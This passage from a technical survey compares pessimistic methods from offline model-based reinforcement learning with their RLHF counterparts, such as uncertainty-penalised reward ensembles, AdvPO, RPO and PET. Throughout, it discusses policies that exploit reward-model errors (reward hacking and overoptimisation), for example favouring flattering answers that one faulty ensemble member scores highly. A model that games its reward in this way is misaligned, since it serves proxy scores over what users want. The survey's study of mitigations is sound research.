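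A player who could keep playing would need less pessimism, because a few more plays on a lucky machine would bring its average down. For the same reason, it can even make sense to try uncertain machines first. Pessimism is therefore most justified when collecting more data is impossible or very expensive.

### Which uncertainty to penalise

The theory requires an error bound but does not specify which ensemble output best approximates one. Disagreement between members seems the natural choice because the policy exploits gaps in the data. MOPO's penalty instead uses the variance each member predicts, which is meant to measure noise. Yu and colleagues compared the two measures.

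They used two D4RL datasets and two tasks that require behaviour outside the recordings. In one task, the half-cheetah must learn to jump from recordings of running. In the other, a four-legged robot must learn to run at a 30-degree angle from recordings of running straight ahead. The table gives average real returns over six training runs, with standard deviations.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, D4RL | Walker, D4RL | Half-cheetah jump | Running at an angle |
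|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

Using a penalty mattered much more than which penalty was used, and it mattered most where the task led away from the data. A penalty based on learned variance matched one based on disagreement on the D4RL datasets and beat it by about 12% on the other two tasks, though results varied by roughly that much between runs. As in PETS, the variance output probably reflects how badly the network fits each region, since these simulators have almost no noise. Even with the penalty, the four-legged robot managed a 45-degree angle but failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

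Besides the total standard deviation, Lu and colleagues tested five penalties on the policies that exploited the model. The table gives each penalty's rank correlation with the true prediction error.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two members' means (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.79 |
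| Total variance | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence between one member and the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first four are close, and the last two are poor, although published methods had used both. Lu and colleagues also tested how well the total standard deviation detects inaccurate predictions and predictions far from the recorded data. It was higher for a prediction among the least accurate 10% than for a more accurate one 90% of the time. It was higher for a prediction among the 10% furthest from the data than for a closer one only 79% of the time. So the penalty tracks the model's errors more closely than unfamiliarity, which leaves the policy free to enter new states where the model is still accurate.

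Other settings also had large effects. Lu and colleagues found that model errors come in spikes and that a rollout can recover from them, so rollouts can be much longer than MBPO's if the penalty is large at the spikes. They used 20-step rollouts, the total standard deviation as the penalty, and the same settings for all 12 D4RL datasets. Their method's average score was 49.0, which is 43% higher than that of MOPO, which used separate settings for each environment.

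They then searched for the best penalty, penalty weight, rollout length and number of models for each dataset. The average score rose to 65.2, against 34.2 for their own implementation of MOPO. On one hopper dataset, the score rose from 17 to 69 with a penalty weight of 37 and rollouts of 42 steps, whereas MOPO's search had covered only the values 1 and 5 for each setting. They appear to have scored the settings in the simulator, which an engineer with only recorded data could not do, so the lower figure of 49.0 is a better guide to practice. COMBO, a pessimistic method with no uncertainty estimate, averaged 64.1.

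The scale of a penalty can matter as much as how it ranks predictions. Total variance is the square of total standard deviation, so the two rank predictions almost identically. Yet the variance brought significant gains on the half-cheetah and never performed well on the hopper.

### One risk measure for noise and ignorance

Rigter and colleagues drop the separate penalty and train the policy to improve its worst outcomes. Their method, 1R2R, uses a risk measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

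At each step of a rollout, 1R2R draws several candidate next states from the ensemble and estimates the value of each. It then picks one at random from those with the lowest values and continues from there. The candidates vary widely where the ensemble members disagree or where every member predicts a lot of noise, so the lowest values are very low. The policy learns to avoid both situations without any change to the reward formula.

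If the outcomes follow a normal distribution, CVaR at 10% is the mean minus 1.75 standard deviations. The windy and icy walks from the earlier example have the same mean and total variance, so both would score 1.09 if speed were the value. 1R2R does not use the fact that more data would help mainly on the ice.

Whether this is sensible depends on what the user wants. Rigter and colleagues tested a currency task in which the policy must exchange 100 units before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. 1R2R averaged 64 on the worst tenth of runs, against 31 without the risk measure, but caution about noise lowered its average over all runs from 100 to 79. On a simulated HIV treatment task, the risk measure improved both averages. On noise-free D4RL tasks, removing the risk measure often made training diverge or perform worse, which suggests that it also protects against missing data.

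1R2R did badly on some datasets that mixed recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert one. When strong random forces acted on the walker, it averaged 11 on the worst tenth of runs, compared with 60 for a model-free method that stays close to the recorded actions.

### Recent work and Bayesian alternatives

MOPO's formula is still a standard component. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the same kind of penalty when training a policy for one robot on a dataset with 200 times as much data from another. Plain MOPO fails on this mixture because its model mainly learns the other robot's dynamics. The ensemble members probably agree with each other because they have plenty of data from that robot, so the penalty would be small despite the error. Guo and colleagues needed a model that represents the two robots' actions separately.

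Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, object to methods that penalize uncertainty one step at a time. These methods learn the dynamics first and then adjust the reward, so the policy's objective never directly includes uncertainty about which model is right. Planning for the worst model includes this uncertainty, but tends to make the policy too cautious.

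PhyB treats the true dynamics as unknown and assigns probabilities to many possible models. For each state and action, it takes ten models and calculates the average value of the next state under each. It then takes a weighted average of the five lowest values, where the weight of each value q is proportional to exp(−q/λ) and λ is usually 0.33. If the five values are 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5, the weighted average is about 4.16, compared with a worst case of 4.0 and a plain average of 4.64.

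This has an advantage over penalising disagreement about the next state. If the models disagree about a robot's arm position but the position doesn't affect later rewards, the models give the same value and PhyB subtracts nothing. The quantity G in the MOPO derivation also has this property, but MOPO loses it by replacing G with a general error bound.

On 18 D4RL datasets, PhyB averaged 91.0, against 65.1 for MOReL and 68.0 for RAMBO, a worst-case method. An earlier Bayesian method, PMDB, had reached 88.2, so most of the improvement came before PhyB. When Lin and colleagues used a single model from the pessimistic group instead of the weighted mixture, the score on one walker dataset fell from 85 to 67. Less pessimism helped on three datasets containing expert behaviour, where keeping all of five models worked better than keeping the lowest five of twelve.

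Lin and colleagues also report a score of 101.6 on the currency task, compared with 78.8 for 1R2R. The comparison is unfair to 1R2R because the scores are averages over all runs, whereas Rigter and colleagues tuned 1R2R for the worst tenth of runs. A method with no dynamics model scored 100.4 on the same task.

Lin and colleagues prove that PhyB's estimated return cannot greatly exceed the real one, but this proof also relies on an assumption, that the true dynamics are very likely to be among the sampled models. They consider this easy to satisfy with enough data and a large pool of models. However, a larger pool would not correct a mistake that all its networks share.

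## The case for direct transfer: penalise uncertain rewards

The most direct proposal is to subtract a reward model's estimated uncertainty from its reward, as MOPO does with the uncertainty of a learned dynamics model. The argument is that RLHF has an easier version of offline control's problem, so the same remedy should work.

### A simpler guarantee than in control

RLHF is easier because a response is a single step, so errors cannot compound. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, and let u be at least as large as the error in r̂ for every prompt and response. Then for any policy,

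average of r ≥ average of (r̂ − u),

where both averages run over the policy's own responses. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the right-hand side, and let π be any other policy. It follows that

true reward of π̂ ≥ average of (r̂ − u) under π̂ ≥ average of (r̂ − u) under π ≥ true reward of π − 2 · average of u under π.

Yu and colleagues proved a version of this guarantee for MOPO that also involves a discount factor, a value function and simulated states. The penalty weight here is 1, whereas the control example with γ = 0.99 needed a weight of 99. The argument still holds if we add a KL penalty to the objective.

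As in control, developers cannot ensure that u is large enough, so they need a substitute. Most have used the disagreement within an ensemble.

### From MOPO to an ensemble of reward models

Coste and colleagues cite MOPO, along with two other papers, as a source of their uncertainty-weighted rule. In place of MOPO's r − λu, they train the policy on

reward = mean of the members' scores − λ · variance of the members' scores.

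The rule differs from MOPO's in two ways. MOPO computes u from the noise levels its members predict, but a standard reward model outputs only a score. Coste and colleagues therefore use disagreement between members, which is meaningful only if the members' scores share a zero point. They also subtract a variance instead of a standard deviation. The right λ therefore depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty.

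They compared this rule with mean optimisation, which uses the average score, and worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest. For example, suppose five members score a flattering answer 9, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and all score a plain answer close to 3.5. Mean optimisation favours the flattering answer because one faulty member raises its average to 4. Worst-case optimisation gives that answer a reward of 2. The uncertainty-weighted rule gives it 0.8, because its variance is 6.4 and λ is 0.5. Both pessimistic rules therefore favour the plain answer.

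### What Coste and colleagues found

The experiments used the gold and proxy design described earlier. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The initial policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

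Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Chua and colleagues gave each dynamics model a different sample of the data, but Coste and colleagues decided against this because reward models trained on less data performed worse.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single-proxy average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimisation, but mean optimisation did when the labels were noisy.

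They also trained policies for 3,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, with no notable loss in gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy had a much lower gold score.

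Coste and colleagues also measured how much the members disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance in their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it was trained with the uncertainty penalty. This supports the proposed explanation, because training on the mean did move the policy towards responses the members disagreed about, and the penalty largely prevented this.

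Most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Ensembles also helped when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy and when the training set was larger or smaller.

However, part of the gain came from averaging. With clean labels, all three rules improved best-of-n by similar amounts, so a more accurate mean score probably explains most of the 30%. The evidence for the penalty itself comes from the results with noisy labels and with PPO. The noise was also artificial, and randomly flipped labels produce errors that tend to average out, whereas real annotators may share a bias that every ensemble member learns.

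### One formula for all three rules

Coste and colleagues chose their rules and the value of λ by experiment. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from a single formula. It replaces the single score for each response with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability.

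An imaginary adversary then chooses a different distribution q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost for moving away from p. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

minimum over q of [average of r under q + β · KL(q ‖ p)].

To find the minimum, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in p by exp(−r/β)/Z. Substituting p in terms of q* turns the expression in brackets into

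β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β log Z.

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals q*. The effective reward is therefore

−β log(average of exp(−r/β)).

When β is very large, the penalty for moving away from p keeps the adversary close to p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

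An ensemble's scores may not be normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten members give a suspicious response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Adversary's probability on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −0.60 | −1.48 |

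At β = 1, the approximation is too lenient because it doesn't account for the dissenting scores all being low. At β = 0.25, it is too harsh and falls below every member's score, whereas the exact value always lies between the lowest score and the mean.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, because a few members give little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. For k members drawn from a normal distribution, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is √(2/(k − 1)). This is 71% for five members, so two equally uncertain responses can easily receive very different penalties by chance. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members.

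In practice, developers still have to choose how cautious to be, even though the formula calculates λ from β, the KL weight already in the training objective. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the formula gives λ = 50, but the PPO runs in which they tracked disagreement used λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal.

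They also derive an optimistic version of the formula. If the trained policy is treated as a Bayesian update of the reference policy, and the uncertain reward is averaged out, the effective reward becomes

β log(average of exp(r/β)).

With β = 1, this gives the suspicious response 1.79, which is above its mean of 1.4. Averaging over uncertainty therefore does not by itself justify a penalty. The reason for a penalty is that the policy searches for responses whose scores are too high, and the adversary represents that danger.

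### Confidence regions in a linear model

If the reward is a linear function of known features, developers can calculate how well the comparisons determine it without using an ensemble. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this case. It writes the reward as θ·φ, where φ is a list of features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of unknown weights. In a language model, φ could be the activations just before the output layer.

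Since annotators only compare responses, the data give information about θ only through differences in features. For each comparison, let d be the features of one response minus those of the other, and let Σ be the average of d·dᵀ over all n comparisons. With high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the Bradley-Terry estimate θ̂:

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ≤ f².

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed, and wide where they rarely did. For a response whose features differ from those of a reference by x, the lowest reward consistent with the ellipsoid is

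θ̂·x − f · √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

Suppose that 99 of 100 comparisons are between responses that differ by one unit of length, and one is between responses that differ by one unit of warmth. If the estimated weights are 0.5 for length and 0.8 for warmth, a policy that optimises the estimated reward without a penalty will make its answers warmer. With f = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1/√0.99, or about 0.10, for an extra unit of length and 0.1/√0.01 = 1 for an extra unit of warmth. The penalised reward is then about 0.40 per unit of length and −0.20 per unit of warmth, so the pessimistic policy makes its answers longer.

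The penalty needs the reference because comparisons provide no information about features that both responses always share. Without it, the penalty for such a feature could be arbitrarily large, even though the feature would not affect which response was better. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

They prove that pessimism can be essential. In one problem with four possible responses, the policy that maximises the plain estimate has an average shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also prove that when the data cover the best policy well enough, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

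The theoretical penalty is far too large to use directly, as was MOPO's. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and rewards between −5 and 5, f is about 30 times an unspecified constant. The proof also assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in fixed features, but reward-model training usually changes the features.

### AdvPO applies the idea to the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply a similar calculation to an ordinary reward model. They argue that pre-training gives a language model features that generalise well, while the output weights depend entirely on the preference data. Most of the uncertainty should therefore come from the output layer. For a response whose last-layer features are e, they estimate it as

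u = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the scale and M is the sum of e·eᵀ over every chosen and rejected response, plus a small constant on the diagonal. M needs to be computed and inverted only once, and the method works with a reward model that has already been trained.

Unlike Σ, the matrix M adds up single responses instead of differences between paired responses. Suppose that some comparisons are between two long answers and the rest are between two short ones. Under M, length counts as well covered, since the data contain many answers of both lengths. But these comparisons don't show whether annotators prefer longer answers, so Σ correctly treats the effect of length as unknown.

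Their training method, AdvPO, also applies pessimism differently from Coste and colleagues. A penalty on each response can assume a different worst-case reward function every time. AdvPO assumes one worst-case set of output weights, and therefore one reward function, for the whole policy. For example, suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and two plausible reward functions score them 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. Taking the lowest score for each response gives an average of 1, but the policy's average is 2 under either function, so AdvPO is less cautious.

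AdvPO also subtracts the average score of a set of reference responses, such as good human-written answers, from the policy's score. The adversary then lowers the policy's advantage over those answers instead of its absolute score.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the uncertainty estimate with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. As PPO overoptimised, the estimate rose with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. It tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, especially on summaries of Reddit posts.

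They then trained reward models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human annotators compare the resulting policies' responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first method in each row won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Assistant dialogues: wins / losses | Reddit summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty on each response vs PPO | 33.5 / 27 | 50 / 30 |
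| AdvPO vs PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs last-layer penalty on each response | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs penalty from the 3-billion-parameter ensemble | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |

The first row is the cleanest test of subtracting uncertainty, and the gain is modest for dialogues and larger for summaries. AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses, so those responses account for much of the lead. AdvPO's lead over the ensemble could also be due to model size, since its reward model was larger than any of the ensemble's members.

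### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer produces a similar estimate by treating the output weights as uncertain. It starts with a normal distribution over the weights, centred on zero, and after training it approximates their updated distribution with another normal distribution centred on the best fit. Each response's score then has a mean and a variance, so Hahami and colleagues' formula μ − σ²/2β applies without further assumptions about the shape of the score's distribution.

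*RewardUQ* (2026) gives the inverse of the weights' covariance as the sum of p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ over the comparisons, plus a term for the initial distribution, where d is again the difference in features and p is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first response. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two responses have equal scores and about 0.045 when one leads by three points. A close comparison therefore reduces uncertainty about five and a half times as much as a predictable one with the same d. The paper's experiments omit this factor to save computation.

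It compares this method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varied scores. The test models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets. The main measure credits confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the uncertainty ranges of the two responses' scores do not overlap.

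The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small output networks beat it on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. A frozen network with a new output layer worked well when the network had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, methods that adjusted the whole network did better. This somewhat weakens AdvPO's argument, because it suggests that general pre-training alone does not provide all the features a reward model needs.

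The *RewardUQ* experiments involved no reinforcement learning, so they do not show which estimate makes the best penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and credits each one according to how its reward compares with the group's average. A penalty that is the same for every response would cancel out. The paper instead reweights the credits according to how uncertain the rewards are. It sets the size of its uncertainty ranges by conformal prediction, which uses the errors on held-out data. It reports less reward hacking and better responses than standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

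### Making ensembles cheaper

Full ensembles need a lot of memory and compute. Five 7-billion-parameter reward models have 35 billion parameters in total, and each model must score every response during training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can save memory by letting ensemble members share one frozen network, with each member adding its own small corrections to the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, the two thin matrices at rank 32 have 262,144 entries between them, or 1.6% as many.

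In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build a diverse ensemble of LoRA reward models. They subtract the standard deviation of the members' rewards, measured relative to its average on earlier responses, from the reward, and keep a separate KL penalty. They say that model-based offline methods, including MOPO and MOReL, inspired their uncertainty penalty.

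They argue that the KL penalty can miss bad responses because it depends on how much more likely a response has become. A bad response that was unlikely before training and is still unlikely receives little or no penalty. If the policy produces it and the reward model scores it highly, training will reinforce it. An uncertainty penalty can discourage such a response the first time it appears.

In Zhai and colleagues' first LoRA ensemble, disagreement rose quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, but then hardly distinguished good responses from overoptimised ones. They attributed this to the ensemble members being too similar, so they added a term to the training loss that pushes the members' corrections in different directions. Disagreement then rose gradually as optimisation continued.

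On a summarisation task with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, training on this ensemble's mean score still led to significant overoptimisation. Adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated the overoptimisation and raised the gold score, while the proxy score fell. This is better evidence for the penalty than a comparison with a single reward model, because both policies used the same ensemble. Zhai and colleagues warn that the method can penalise good responses too heavily when they are only slightly unfamiliar.

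*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives less favourable evidence for penalising uncertainty. It compared three-member ensembles on a 7-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4 as the judge. In best-of-n sampling, full and LoRA ensembles did best. In PPO, the full ensemble needed too much memory to run, but the LoRA ensemble beat both a single reward model and an ensemble that shared everything except the output layer. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean worked about as well as using the mean alone, so the gain came from averaging.

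An ensemble needs the fewest extra weights when its members share everything except the output layer, since each extra member then adds only a few thousand. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues trained three output layers on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of the three scores. Over 15 passes of PPO, the gold score stayed close to that of a full three-member ensemble, while a policy trained on a single reward model overoptimised. The shared model also needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

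This result is surprising because members that share a network may also share its errors. Singh's dynamics model had the same design, and its members disagreed far too little compared with its errors. Taking the lowest score may still help if the output layers rank responses differently, even when their scores are too close together. All these experiments used policies of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how well the methods work on much larger models.

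### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Another way to avoid running several reward models is to merge them into one. Ramé and colleagues' 2024 method, weight-averaged reward models (WARM), averages the parameters of separately trained reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), this makes rewards more reliable on unfamiliar responses. Scoring a response with the merged model takes no more compute than with a single reward model.

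For linear output layers on the same features, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the scores. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, but the linear case shows how merging hides disagreement. If eight members score a response 2 and two score it −1, the merged model gives it 1.4, the same score as a response that all ten members rate at 1.4. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up information about the distribution of rewards in exchange for robustness. A developer who wants to penalise disagreement must therefore keep the separate models or add another uncertainty estimate, such as a Bayesian last layer.

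## The case for pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty penalty requires an estimate of how wrong each reward might be, and developers have no measured reward to check that estimate against. Some researchers accept the argument for pessimism but think they can be pessimistic without an estimate. They change the training objective so that a policy gains little from anything the data do not support. This idea also comes from offline control.

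### COMBO lowers values where the data run out

Many control methods train a value function alongside the policy. It estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, make this function pessimistic. Like MOPO, their method runs the policy inside a learned dynamics model, but it leaves the rewards alone. It trains Q on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps, with an extra term in the loss:

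β · (average Q on imagined steps − average Q on recorded steps).

Minimising this term pushes Q down wherever the policy goes in the model and up wherever the recordings went. The two pushes cancel where the recordings and the imagined steps overlap. If Q is a table with one entry for each state-action pair, every update subtracts

β · (ρ − d) / (f · d + (1 − f) · ρ),

where ρ is the pair's share of the imagined steps, d is its share of the recorded steps, and f is the fraction of training data that comes from the recordings. With f at 0.5, a pair that is equally common in both loses nothing. A pair ten times as common in the imagined steps loses 1.64β. One that never occurs in the recordings loses 2β, whether or not the model is right about it.

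Yu and colleagues prove that if β is large enough, the learned value of a policy, averaged over starting states, does not exceed its real value. A smaller β is enough when the model is accurate. The unknown model error therefore still affects how large β must be, but the method doesn't need a separate error estimate for every step.

The COMBO paper argues that separate uncertainty estimates are unreliable. On the half-cheetah jump and angled-run tasks that MOPO introduced, a straight line fitted between MOPO's uncertainty estimate and the true model error predicted the error poorly. COMBO's average returns on these tasks were 5,309 and 2,777, against 4,017 and 2,531 for MOPO. In a third task, where a robot arm had to close a door after training on recordings of an arm opening it, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time and MOPO 66%. These results show that COMBO copes well when the policy has to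 go beyond the training data, but they do not prove that bad estimates held MOPO back. Lu and colleagues later got much better scores from MOPO's approach by changing its settings.

### RAMBO trains the dynamics model as an adversary

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, look for the policy with the highest return in the worst plausible dynamics model. A model is plausible if its predictions on the recorded steps stay close, on average, to those of the best-fitting model. Away from the recordings it can predict anything. To approximate the worst model, they train the dynamics model to minimise

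λ · (the policy's value in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions).

Training goes as follows:

1. Fit the dynamics model to the recordings in the ordinary way.
2. Run the policy in the model for a few steps from recorded states, and update the policy on the results.
3. Update the model with the loss above. This makes an imagined next state less likely if it is better than the value function expected, and more likely if it is worse.
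4. Repeat the second and third steps.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a stumble adds speed, and the recordings contain no such stumble. Changing the prediction to a fall lowers the policy's value without reducing the likelihood of the recorded data. Predicting a fall during an ordinary stride would contradict thousands of recorded steps, so when λ is small, the model's prediction for an ordinary stride barely changes.

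The set of plausible models contains the true dynamics with high probability. When it does, the policy's real return is at least its return in the worst model in the set. This guarantee applies to the exact worst case, which the alternating updates only approximate.

On the 12 D4RL datasets, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 57.9 for the same method without the adversarial updates and 64.1 for COMBO. Its average fell to 65.5 when Rigter and colleagues chose the settings without the simulator. On some datasets, it did best with λ at zero. RAMBO did badly at steering a four-legged robot through mazes, where it averaged 11 and the best method without a dynamics model averaged 63.

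### An adversarial reward model reduces to a supervised loss

In RLHF, the reward model can be the adversary. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for the policy π that does best against the least favourable reward function r:

maximise over π the minimum over r of η · (average of r(x, a) − r(x, b) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)) + loss(r).

Here a is a response from the policy, b is a response from a baseline, and loss(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. The adversary's objective favors shrinking the policy's lead over the baseline but penalizes each comparison the adversary explains badly. The baseline serves the same purpose as the reference in Zhu and colleagues' penalty.

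Training two large models against each other tends to be unstable. Liu and colleagues avoid this by reducing the problem to a single loss:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary picks a reward function first and the policy responds. Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the solution stays the same.
2. For a fixed reward function, the best policy has a known formula. It gives response a the probability π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Its average reward minus the KL charge equals β log Z.
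3. Rearrange the formula to get r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. The policy now determines the reward function, up to a constant for each prompt.
4. Put this into the objective. The two β log Z terms cancel, and the baseline response contributes −β log π(b) plus a constant.

What remains is a loss for the policy alone:

loss(β log(π/π₀)) − ηβ · (average of log π(b)).

The first term is the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is an ordinary supervised loss, which makes the baseline responses more likely. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the combined method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

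A simple example shows why DPO alone is not enough. Suppose three possible responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first beat the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, no matter how the other two share the rest, so the policy could give the worst response half the time. The supervised term prevents this by pushing all the probability onto the first response.

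The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is in the set that the adversary searches. Under this assumption, RPO's shortfall against any policy that the data cover shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. However, the bound contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where R is the largest possible reward. When R is 5, this factor is about 22,000, and the bound is too loose to be useful below about 7 million comparisons.

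Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each test used only 150 prompts, so neither result is clearly better than chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 23.3% with RPO and 21.2% with DPO for one model, and 15.5% and 15.4% for the other.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

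In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) keep a separate reward model and drop the KL penalty. They argue that an adversary already provides enough pessimism, and that the KL penalty also excludes good policies that are far from the reference policy.

The method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model r. At each step it draws up to 64 responses to a prompt and finds the one with the highest score under r. It then adjusts r to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while still predicting the annotators' choices. This loop doesn't need to train a policy, because best-of-n sampling with r already gives the highest average r among all the ways of using a reward model to pick one of n responses. Once r is pessimistic, a policy trains against it in the usual way.

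Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with 1-billion-parameter models. A larger language model judged how often the policy's summary beat a human-written one. The table gives these win rates after PPO training, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9) | 7.2% (193) |
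| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12) | 40.8% (114) |

Training without a KL penalty ruined the policy when it used the ordinary reward model, but not when it used the pessimistic one. This is strong evidence that PET removes errors a policy would otherwise exploit. But the best result with PET is only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so in this test PET could replace the penalty but barely improved on it. The gain was clearer in best-of-64 sampling, where PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

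They also trained policies to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that supplied the preference labels also scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET reached 98.3%, against 95.0% for DPO and 93.5% for RPO. RPO also did worse than DPO on the summaries, with 34.0% against 38.8%, which casts some doubt on the small gains Liu and colleagues found.

PET's guarantee has the same form as RPO's and also assumes that the true reward function is in the set. It covers only policies that use best-of-n sampling, so the PPO results have no theoretical guarantee.

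### Why chi-squared gives a guarantee that KL does not

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy rather than the reward model. Let z be the ratio π/π₀, which is how many times more likely a response is under the policy π than under the reference policy π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log z over the policy's responses, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of z over the same responses, minus one.

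The average of z matters because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves. Call it C, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, leaving aside the constant that comparisons cannot determine. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average error on the new policy's responses is at most √C · ε. This product never exceeds βC + ε²/4β, so

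true reward of π ≥ learned reward of π − β · C − ε²/4β.

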